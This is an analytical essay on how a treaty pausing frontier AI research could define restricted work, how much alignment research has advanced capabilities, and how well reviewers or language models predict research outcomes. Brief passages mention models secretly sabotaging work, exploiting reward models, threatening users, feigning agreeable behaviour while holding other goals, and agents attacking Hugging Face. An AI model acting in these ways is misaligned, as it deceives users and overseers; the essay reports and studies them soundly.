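Small tests can also mislead. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, industry practitioners find that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A regulator who tested discoveries only on a small model might therefore restrict an idea that is useless at scale and permit one as important as the transformer. Testing on a large model would be more accurate, but the regulator would then be running the experiment that the pause was meant to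 prevent.

Small gains also accumulate. Suppose a rule permits any project that makes training no more than 10% more efficient. If twelve projects a year each reach that limit and their gains combine fully, efficiency rises by a factor of

1.1^12 ≈ 3.1

which is about the yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for the period before any pause. In practice some of the gains would overlap. Still, a per-project limit would need to be very low or come with a limit on the total, and a gain of 1 or 2% is hard to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

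### Resources

The simplest definition would restrict experiments above a certain size. Inspectors would count chips or FLOP without having to read the research. The treaty already contains a limit that could be used, since it requires clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in monitored facilities. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

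Such a rule would miss much of the work that matters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found around half of these methods using less than 8 H100 equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100 equivalents is half the treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which a training run needs approval. Lowering the cluster limit would not help much, since the paper identifies no way to find every cluster of that size.

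A resource limit would still hinder capabilities research by preventing large tests, but it would also restrict alignment projects that need a strong model. Testing whether a leading model deceives its users can require running it many thousands of times, while a mathematician designing a better optimiser may need only a few chips for the first year.

### Six projects under four definitions

The table below compares the four rules by applying them to a typical version of each project listed. The purpose rule restricts projects whose main aim is more capable or cheaper general AI. The method rule restricts new methods of the kinds listed in Article II. The effect rule restricts results that make training more than 10% more efficient, or that improve a model's abilities by as much as that saving would. The resource rule restricts projects that need more than 16 H100 equivalents.

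| Project | Purpose | Method | Effect | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster optimiser | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Permitted until large tests |
| An interpretability tool | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Depends on the model studied |
| A better method of training on feedback | Disputed | Restricted | Disputed | Depends on the model trained |
| An oversight scheme using AI critics | Permitted | Disputed | Disputed | Probably restricted |
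| A sabotage evaluation | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Probably restricted |
| A training-data filter | Disputed | Restricted | Disputed | Permitted until large tests |

The optimiser and the interpretability tool are easy to classify under every rule except the resource rule. An interpretability researcher might occasionally discover which parts of a network contribute little to its output, and so help someone design a more efficient one. The effect rule would restrict that result, but only after the discovery.

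A sabotage evaluation tests whether a model would secretly spoil the work it is doing, for example by planting faults in code. Article IV mentions this kind of work as eligible for an exception. However, testers may train a copy of the model to sabotage as well as it can, to learn what the original might be capable of. If they invented a new training method for this, the method rule would apply to them too.

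Training on feedback is harder to classify because its purpose is usually mixed. A developer wants a model that follows instructions and does not lie, and such a model also sells better. The method mostly makes models more useful rather than reducing the computation needed for pre-training, so a regulator who counted only training computation would permit it, while one who tested the model on practical tasks might restrict it.

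In the oversight scheme, one model looks for flaws in another model's answers and a human judge reads the criticism. If people use the critic only to check finished answers, it changes no weights and falls outside Article II's definition. If a developer rewards the answering model for answers that survive criticism, the critic becomes part of a training algorithm and might teach that model to write better code as well as more honest answers. The software is the same in both cases, and the person who uses it for training may work in a different team from the person who built it, so a description of the original project would not show whether the definition covers the critic.

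The effect rule works best for data filters. One filter might remove instructions for growing dangerous viruses, which leaves a model less capable in that area. Another might remove badly written web pages, which makes training more efficient. The same program could do both, given different examples of what to remove. The method rule would restrict both as data selection, although the first is useful safety work. The purpose rule would permit the first and restrict the second if everyone was honest, but a company could claim to be removing harmful text while mostly removing badly written text. Measuring the trained model would help expose this. If better data drives much of algorithmic progress, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, exempting every filter with a safety label could allow a large share of that progress to continue.

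All three disputed projects involve training or could easily come to involve it. Alignment researchers who only observe models would have little trouble under most definitions, but nearly any definition would put those who try to change how models behave close to the limit of what is allowed.

### Whether a research ban would slow alignment

In online discussion of the MIRI report, one critic argued that a ban on AI research would greatly slow alignment research. On this view, alignment researchers benefit from money, talent and computing power as well as a longer pause, and from more capable AI systems, which they can both study and use as assistants. The critic wanted developers to work out how capable a model could safely be and then do alignment research on models near that level.

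Another participant replied that the governing body could make exceptions. If safety researchers needed more computing power and an independent panel agreed, the body could commission a data centre for them. The participant added that existing models would also help a lot, because developers would probably have reached the limit of what was safe before any treaty took effect.

Scher and colleagues answer part of the objection when they discuss having AI systems do alignment research. They argue that early systems might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. This is a reasonable argument against building stronger assistants, but it does not address the loss to human researchers who could no longer develop training methods for the models they already have.

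The treaty partly supports the other participant's reply. Article IV allows exceptions for large training runs, and under Article VIII researchers can ask the division to move a boundary. But alignment researchers would have to win each exception from a body in which the United States and China can each block a change. Until then, they would work under threat of punishment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that penalties could include prison, and guesses that criminalisation would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. It gives no figure for alignment research. Still, a law-abiding researcher who cannot tell whether a feedback method is legal will probably choose another subject, and the vague wording of Article VIII would make such cases common.

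A clearer article could combine the four definitions. Article II's list of methods would determine which projects had to register, since researchers can check a list in advance. A registered project would count as controlled rather than banned if its alignment question required the listed method at the proposed scale, which is the justification test from the biological convention. A limit on resources would determine how closely inspectors watched the project. If the team measured an unexpected gain in capability, it would report the gain to the division before publishing, through the secure channel that Article IX already requires for accidental discoveries.

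This would give alignment researchers a right to continue under stated conditions, whereas the present draft only lets them ask for permission. It would also give a dishonest laboratory cover, as vaccine work did for Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mostly on how often reviewers could recognise a false justification and how much the honest projects would inadvertently advance capabilities.

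## How much alignment research has raised capabilities

A rule that protects honest alignment projects also protects any capability gains they produce. This spillover can happen in four ways, some much easier for a regulator to see than others.

### How spillover happens

In the simplest case, a developer reuses an alignment method to raise capabilities, for instance by keeping the training procedure and changing the reward. A reviewer has a fair chance of foreseeing this, because the project proposal describes the method.

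Alignment research can also produce insights that help people design new networks. For example, an engineer might learn from interpretability research how a transformer retrieves a name that appeared earlier in the text, then build a network that does the same with less compute. A rule about training methods would not cover the interpretability research, because the researchers didn't invent a training method.

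Alignment research also raises capabilities by increasing sales. Better-behaved models bring in more revenue and investment, which the developer can spend on chips. A selective pause would weaken this effect, since the developer could not lawfully spend the money on better training methods, though it could spend it on lobbying to end the pause.

Finally, alignment research can raise capabilities through the people who do it. Someone who learns to train large models for safety experiments can take that skill to a capabilities team, or write software that both teams use. A pause might move people in the other direction, as capabilities researchers who had lost their projects looked for work in alignment.

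### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into InstructGPT.

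The researchers trained the model in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

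The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred an InstructGPT the same size as GPT-3 85% of the time. The two training stages for the larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was more cost-effective for OpenAI than training larger ones, at least for its customers' tasks.

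RLHF mainly made abilities that GPT-3 already had easier to use. Contractors preferred the small InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many weights. At a threefold improvement each year, methods would take about four and a half years to save that much computation. The preference doesn't show an equal gain in efficiency, though, because the contractors were judging how well answers suited customers' requests, almost half of which were for pieces of writing. A small model that does what the customer asked can easily beat a large one that doesn't. Feedback training made the model worse on several standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

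That was very valuable commercially. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Other researchers soon simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several successors, including direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, and a variant that needs only a label marking a single answer as desirable or undesirable.

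Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and for a time led OpenAI's work on applying it to language models, defends that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He "wildly" guesses that his own contribution to RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thinks that training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF or some cruder substitute once they needed it. As for the benefits, more ambitious ways of supervising AI, such as debate between models, use the same techniques, so researchers had to get the basic version working first.

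In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and that RLHF deserved at least half the credit. He and Christiano agreed that $10 billion was perhaps 2 to 5% of a year's AI investment, broadly defined. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI and because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

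They also looked for evidence on whether imitation would have done as well. OpenAI had trained one version of its GPT-3.5 model to imitate highly rated answers and the next with reinforcement learning, and Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. This is a weak test, since OpenAI may have changed the pre-training data too. The commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft had reportedly trained it without RLHF, but Christiano replied that the company had probably just trained it badly.

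Both sets of numbers are only informed guesses, but Christiano makes two concessions that matter for a pause. He had expected debate and similar schemes to start working on quite small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to adopt RLHF and lost little, which means the spillover came before much of the safety benefit. He also thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models in general. OpenAI's feedback team had to build a lot of software for large language models while colleagues were developing GPT-2. If he is right, the movement of skilled people into language model work mattered more than RLHF itself.

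His main defence, that others would soon have done the same, would be much weaker during a selective pause. An alignment team that publishes a method brings it forward by a year or two at most when every company is free to develop it, but might bring it forward by a decade when the law forbids everyone else to look for it.

### Interpretability and the design of networks

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. They argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes this finding as one of only two known "bridges" between a mechanism inside a language model and the model's overall error. The finding is useful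 to engineers because it identifies a small skill that any rival to the transformer would need.

Fu, Dao and colleagues used it this way in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), while working on state space models, which carry a compressed memory forward through a text. A transformer compares every word with every other (an operation called attention), so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For a state space model, computation grows almost in proportion to the length. State space models therefore needed less computation on long texts, but they predicted language less well.

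To find out why, the researchers trained small networks on two artificial tasks from the interpretability work. The induction task required recalling the symbol that had followed a special marker. Associative recall required reading pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and then giving the number paired with one of the letters. Existing state space models did badly, so the researchers designed a layer called H3, with one component to store the last few symbols, another to store a symbol for the rest of the text, and multiplications to compare them. They then trained larger networks on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, where lower is better.

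| Network | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

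H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, which is good evidence that the insight helped. But the last two rows show that once the designers put two ordinary attention layers back into the network, the older Gated State Spaces model did almost as well as H3, so the new layer accounted for very little of the gain in the best networks. Associative recall was also an established test before anyone had found induction heads, and Fu and colleagues' gains in training speed came from a separate algorithm that makes better use of the chips.

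*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) went further and removed attention altogether. It reports matching the quality of a GPT-style transformer with 20% less computation, in models with a few hundred million weights. *LOLAMEME* (2024) lists the artificial tasks used to test Hyena, including associative recall, counting and arithmetic, and places them in the tradition of interpretability research. A 20% saving would equal two to three months of progress at a threefold yearly rate if it held for large models and were due entirely to interpretability research, but neither condition is likely to hold in full.

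In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, published Mamba, a state space model that builds on H3. They also tested it on an induction task. Nvidia has since combined Mamba layers with attention in its Nemotron models. An insight from alignment research thus contributed to commercial systems, but only through several later inventions, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

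Cases like this started a debate about whether interpretability researchers should publish. Supporters of publishing usually argue that it lets outsiders check the findings and attracts students, who join a field when they can read its results. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* adds that such research could help people anticipate safety problems in more powerful models. The research is of little use for this if developers never see it. Opponents reply that capabilities researchers are far more numerous and can use a finding to improve a network faster than anyone can turn it into a safety technique. In 2023 the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers would publish freely except for work with high potential to raise capabilities, which they would first show to a few trusted people.

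The induction heads result shows how hard that compromise would be to apply. It helped researchers design networks because it explained where much of a transformer's performance comes from, and alignment researchers valued it for the same reason. A policy strict enough to have held it back would probably have held back much of the best work in the field. The gain from H3 and Hyena seems too small to justify that in ordinary times, but it would matter more during a pause that left few other sources of new designs.

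### Step-by-step supervision and AI feedback

A model rewarded only for correct final answers may reach them through reasoning its developers would not approve of. Some alignment researchers therefore proposed rewarding each step of the reasoning. In 2023 a team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements on single steps in solutions to mathematics problems and trained a reward model on them. The team then used the reward model to choose among many attempted solutions to each problem in a sample from a hard benchmark. The chosen solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% when the team used a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers presented rewarding each step as an alignment method with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that it made the model more capable as well as easier to oversee.

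In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) criticize the alignment label as too generous. They complain that "scalable oversight" increasingly refers to feedback on reasoning steps and better performance at mathematics, instead of work on particular safety problems.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Hunter Lightman, who led the step-by-step study, worked on o1. This looks like direct spillover, but OpenAI has not published enough detail about the training method to confirm it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its own reasoning model, R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, which a computer program could check. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried rewarding individual steps, but gave up because they found it hard to define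 a step or judge whether one was right, and because a model can learn to exploit the network that judges the steps. So developers could build reasoning models without the alignment researchers' method.

RLHF probably contributed more. DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of PPO, which Ouyang and colleagues had used, and by 2024 developers had years of practice in applying reinforcement learning to language models. They could keep much of the procedure and replace the reward for answers people prefer with a reward for correct answers. But PPO came from general research on robots and games, so alignment researchers contributed a demonstration and some engineering experience more than the underlying idea.

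AI feedback can replace human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Ouyang's contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method for training a model to refuse harmful requests and explain why. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers, then judges answers in place of people. Developers now also use models to grade work that no program can check, such as essays and reports, so they can apply reinforcement learning to many more tasks. This may be the broadest capabilities benefit of any alignment method, although companies needed a substitute for human graders anyway and would surely have tried using models.

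### What correlations across models can show

These cases are well known because somebody noticed the spillover, so they are weak evidence about the typical alignment project. Ren and colleagues tried to examine the field more systematically by asking whether researchers' safety tests measure something different from capability.

They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of ability, including mathematics problems, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most:

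capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the models. The researchers arranged every safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, then compared the models' ranking on each safety test with their ranking by capability. The result, a Spearman correlation, is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

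| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used in oversight experiments | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment of different groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
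| Avoiding unethical acts in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −53.0% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests largely track capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the "safetywashing" of the paper's title.

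This is useful to know when reading a company's claims, but it doesn't measure spillover. A high correlation shows that more capable models tend to do better on a safety test. It doesn't show whether research that improves the safety score also makes a model more capable, which is what a pause designer needs to know. For example, the paper reports a 95.5% correlation across chat models between accuracy and the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Yet a researcher can improve one model's Brier score by correcting its overconfidence, which changes none of its answers and so doesn't make it more capable.

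Low correlations are no more reassuring. The figure for flattery means that more capable models flatter people more, but it doesn't measure the side effects of research on preventing flattery. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established tests, even though it influenced H3.

The numbers are also imprecise. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true value from about −10% to 65%. That range assumes the models are independent, but several come from the same families. All of the models predate reasoning models.

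### Testing a single method

Training a model with and without a method, then comparing the results, shows the method's effect more reliably than a correlation does. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose that safety researchers do this routinely. They call increases in general ability that are side effects of safety work "capabilities externalities". Their test measures how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. They recommend that researchers try to improve the ratio of safety to capability, and that more cautious researchers look for methods that do not change general capability.

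Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system recognises inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image models are better at this by default, but some methods improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy. Those methods pass, while a method that improves detection only by making the model more accurate fails, because detection would have improved anyway as models got better.

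The large InstructGPT model gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where it should have relied only on the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It scored about the same as GPT-3 or slightly worse on standard tests of ability. By these measures, RLHF improved safety with almost no externality, yet it helped make possible the best-known AI product. RLHF would have failed the test badly if the second step had used customers' preferences to measure capability. A regulator who adopted the test would have to decide beforehand whether usefulness counts as capability.

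The test also misses capability gains that come from insights, since a paper on induction heads, for example, offers no method to switch on and off. It doesn't capture the effects of people changing jobs or of another team adapting the method years later. It is still the most practical existing tool for a project that trains models, because it measures causal effects directly and a laboratory could run it in weeks.

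Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They answer that many important problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can rely on everyone else to make models more capable. Safety researchers couldn't rely on everyone else for this during a selective pause.

A pause depends most on the share of all algorithmic progress that alignment research causes, which neither the correlations nor the test measures. Citation counts would not measure it either. For example, Fu and colleagues cite interpretability research as the source of their tasks, but the citation cannot show how much of H3's performance came from that research.

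How much a pause would slow algorithmic progress depends on the share of that progress that comes from alignment research. Suppose methods now become 3 times as efficient each year, alignment research causes a fraction f of that improvement (measured in logarithms), and a pause stops all the rest. Methods would then improve by a factor of 3^f each year. Over ten years, they would become 1.7 times as efficient if f is 5%, 9 times if it is 20%, and 243 times if it is 50%. Christiano expects the share to be small, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. But many capabilities researchers might move into alignment when the pause began, which could increase the share.

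### Whether alignment can advance alone

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks it is a mistake to try to separate alignment research from capabilities research. She argued against a pause in a 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised in *Pause For Thought*. She argued that engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, and learn by observing its faults, trying a correction and seeing whether it worked. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well, so they would soon have little left to learn from them.

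She lists RLHF, AI feedback and model-written critiques as the field's main successes. She accepts the objection that these also make models more capable, and takes it as evidence that alignment and capabilities research can hardly be separated. She concludes that alignment research may not be able to thrive while capabilities research stands still. She adds that requiring officials to check every safety project for spillover into capabilities would slow safety research, as the FDA slows new medicines.

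Belrose expects alignment research to stagnate during a pause, as she says it did before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose AI to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose believes that some ideas from that period still mislead people.

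Several participants disputed her account. Daniel Filan pointed out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of her examples of outdated theory, got some things right and described something like the direction of today's research. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes objected to the claim that alignment was going well. They argued that a model that has learned to say agreeable things to the people in charge of it may still have different goals, so a chatbot's good behaviour proves little about whether it is aligned.

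Others accepted that alignment researchers need strong models and concluded that development should continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause". It would give researchers the most informative models that are safe to have, but it would be hard to time because nobody knows when AI will become dangerous.

The historical comparison is limited because researchers before 2020 were few and had no capable models, while researchers in a pause that began today would keep models far stronger than GPT-4. These models also have serious faults to study, as OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked Hugging Face. Belrose's argument would apply again later in a long pause, once researchers had learned most of what they could from the existing models. No one knows how many years that would take.

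Belrose's claim that the two fields are inseparable depends on what counts as alignment. All her examples are ways of training a model or giving it feedback, where the two fields overlap most. Resistance to jailbreaks does not correlate positively with capability in Ren and colleagues' data, but she considers it separate from alignment and thinks too much of it could do harm. Alignment is more like making a better product when people define it narrowly as getting a model to do what its users want.

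Even if she is right that alignment and capabilities research are inseparable, that doesn't mean capabilities research should continue. Someone who worries more about dangerous AI than about slow alignment research could accept her premise and conclude that both should stop.

### When spillover is worth accepting

The commenter argued that RLHF must have done net harm if it sped up capabilities at all. Christiano replied that one has to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit. A small example shows how a reviewer might make that comparison during a pause.

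Suppose that a cap on training computation is in force and that permitted models will become dangerous once training methods are 10 times as efficient as today. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the time left is

T = ln 10 / ln g

An alignment project that also makes training s times as efficient uses up ln s / ln g years of T. With no limit on research, g might be 3, which makes T about two years. Under a selective pause in which alignment research produces a fifth of the earlier progress, g falls to about 1.25 and T rises to a little over ten years.

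| Efficiency gained through spillover | Time lost if g = 3 | Time lost if g = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 months | 1 month |
| 10% | 1 month | 5 months |
| 30% | 3 months | 14 months |

Suppose a project solves one problem that would otherwise have taken alignment researchers three months, but also makes training 10% more efficient. Without limits on research, this spillover into capabilities uses up one month, so the project gains two months on balance. During the pause, the same spillover uses up five months, so the project loses two. To break even during the pause, it could raise training efficiency by at most 6%.

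A project that speeds up all later alignment research is easier to justify. A 10% gain in efficiency uses up about 4% of the remaining time at either rate of progress, so a tool is worth having if it makes every alignment researcher more than about 4% faster from now on. But if reviewers believe that only one such tool in four will help, while the spillover is certain, the promised speed-up has to be about 17%.

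## How reliably reviewers could judge single projects

A rule meant to stop dangerous work requires reviewers to estimate a project's spillover before the work begins, so that they can weigh it against the benefits. Suppose a team proposes to trace which training examples teach a model to deceive. If the method works, developers could use it to find and delete those examples, but they could also use it to find the examples that teach a model the most mathematics and collect more like them. Reviewers would have to judge whether the method will work, how soon someone would think of the second use, how much computation that use could save, and whether the saving would hold in a large training run.

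No experiment seems to have tested panels on exactly this question. The nearest evidence comes from conferences that had two committees judge the same papers, from attempts to forecast experiments with language models, and from biology, where officials have had to decide which experiments might make a germ more dangerous.

### Registering plans in advance

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers register their research plans with the authorities before starting. They count as high-risk if they are likely to do restricted research that matters, for instance because their lawful work is similar or because they have the skills and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify. Officials would screen each plan, perhaps with software to save time.

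Scher expects registration mainly to prevent people from doing restricted research by accident. It would also leave cheats with fewer excuses. If inspectors found restricted work in a registered laboratory, either the authorities had misclassified the laboratory's plan or the laboratory had evaded the register, which would itself be a flagrant violation.

In the United States, ethics boards already approve experiments on people in advance, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews plans for clinical trials. But those reviewers mostly ask whether the planned procedures could hurt the participants. A capabilities panel would have to forecast what other people could do with a result that doesn't exist yet. Scher concedes that "predicting downstream effects of research is inherently difficult" and gives no estimate of how often reviewers would be right.

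Panel review is also difficult because machine learning research moves quickly. A researcher may run an experiment overnight and choose the next one in the morning. The project would be very slow if the panel had to approve every change, but if the panel approved a broad plan instead, it would know much less about what it had approved.

### How often expert reviewers agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice measured how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 (25.9%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

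The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. That figure slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

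Raw disagreement is hard to interpret when most papers fail. Two committees that rejected nearly everything at random would agree most of the time. A fairer measure compares the disagreement with what chance alone would produce:

agreement beyond chance = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Committees that decided at random would score 0% and committees that always agreed would score 100%.

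| What the committees judged | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept a paper, 2014 | 25.9% | 37.5% | 31% |
| Whether to accept a paper, 2021 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% |
| Whether to send a paper for ethics review, 2021 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 11% |

The last row is the most worrying for a research ban, because the reviewers were looking for a few problem papers among many harmless ones. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Either most of the flags were mistaken, or each set of committees missed most of the papers with real problems. The numbers are small, and reviewers had little guidance on what to flag. The NeurIPS organisers wrote afterwards that even the specialist ethics reviewers needed to agree more closely on what counts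 as an issue.

Agreement also fell when the committees picked the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25. Three papers were on both lists. A panel looking for the few projects that would advance capabilities most might have similar trouble.

Conference acceptance is partly a matter of taste, and a panel applying a written rule about capabilities might be more consistent. But the 2014 reviewers also made a judgment closer to what a pause would require, marking each paper as either potentially having a major impact or unlikely to have much. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that the two committees' impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27. Among accepted papers, impact scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the logarithm of citation counts seven years later, so they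 explained less than 3% of the variation.

Citations are a crude measure of influence and don't directly measure capabilities. The correlation would probably have been higher if it had included rejected papers, since reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones would matter. But one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. A regulator could probably rely on such reviewers to approve inconsequential work, but not to recognise an advance as important as the transformer.

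### Whether language models could forecast the results

Language models might do better than human reviewers, since they can read far more papers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Models without this training did no better than guessing.

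Twenty-five experts in language processing also judged 45 of the harder pairs. Five experts considered each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The trained model was right for 64.4% of the same pairs. It did about as well on unpublished ideas, with 21 correct out of 33, though that sample is too small to rule out luck. The experts also tended to overrate ideas with complicated mathematics, so a company could lead reviewers to underrate an important method by describing it plainly.

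The result may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on a similar task and also reached 77% in language processing. The same model scored 46% on other subjects, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. That is still better than guessing, which would score about 25% because their scoring counts an answer as wrong if it changes when the two ideas swap places. But a research ban would push people toward methods unlike those in the training data, and it would cut off the new results needed to train a better forecaster.

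Predicting how much an idea will achieve is harder than choosing the better of two ideas. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked five leading models to predict experimental results as numbers. AI systems proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine learning tasks, with half the changes meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The models saw the task, the code and the exact edit, which is much more than a research plan would contain. The researchers then made each change and compared the result with the models' predictions.

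The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. It predicted the size less well, with an R² of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Its R² varied by task, from 0.94 on sorting abusive comments to 0.39 on recognising dog breeds. The R² for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

All five models underestimated large changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict something closer to the average, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the models. It is still a serious problem for a regulator, because the rare large discovery does the most damage to a pause, and even a sensible forecast will usually make it look ordinary.

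A company can tolerate such errors more easily than a regulator can. Under a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first out of many would yield about 70% of the gain from the best one, which is very useful to a company deciding what to try first. But a regulator has to judge each project correctly, and any project it permits by mistake will go ahead.

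Language models are improving quickly at a related skill, choosing experiments during a project. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts direct the same kind of research on eight tasks, with a separate AI system writing the code. Opus 5.5 reached a given result with 2.3 times less computation than the best human attempt, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). But the researchers designed the tasks to give quick feedback, so a model could correct a bad guess with its next experiment, whereas a panel reading a plan gets no feedback until after it has decided.

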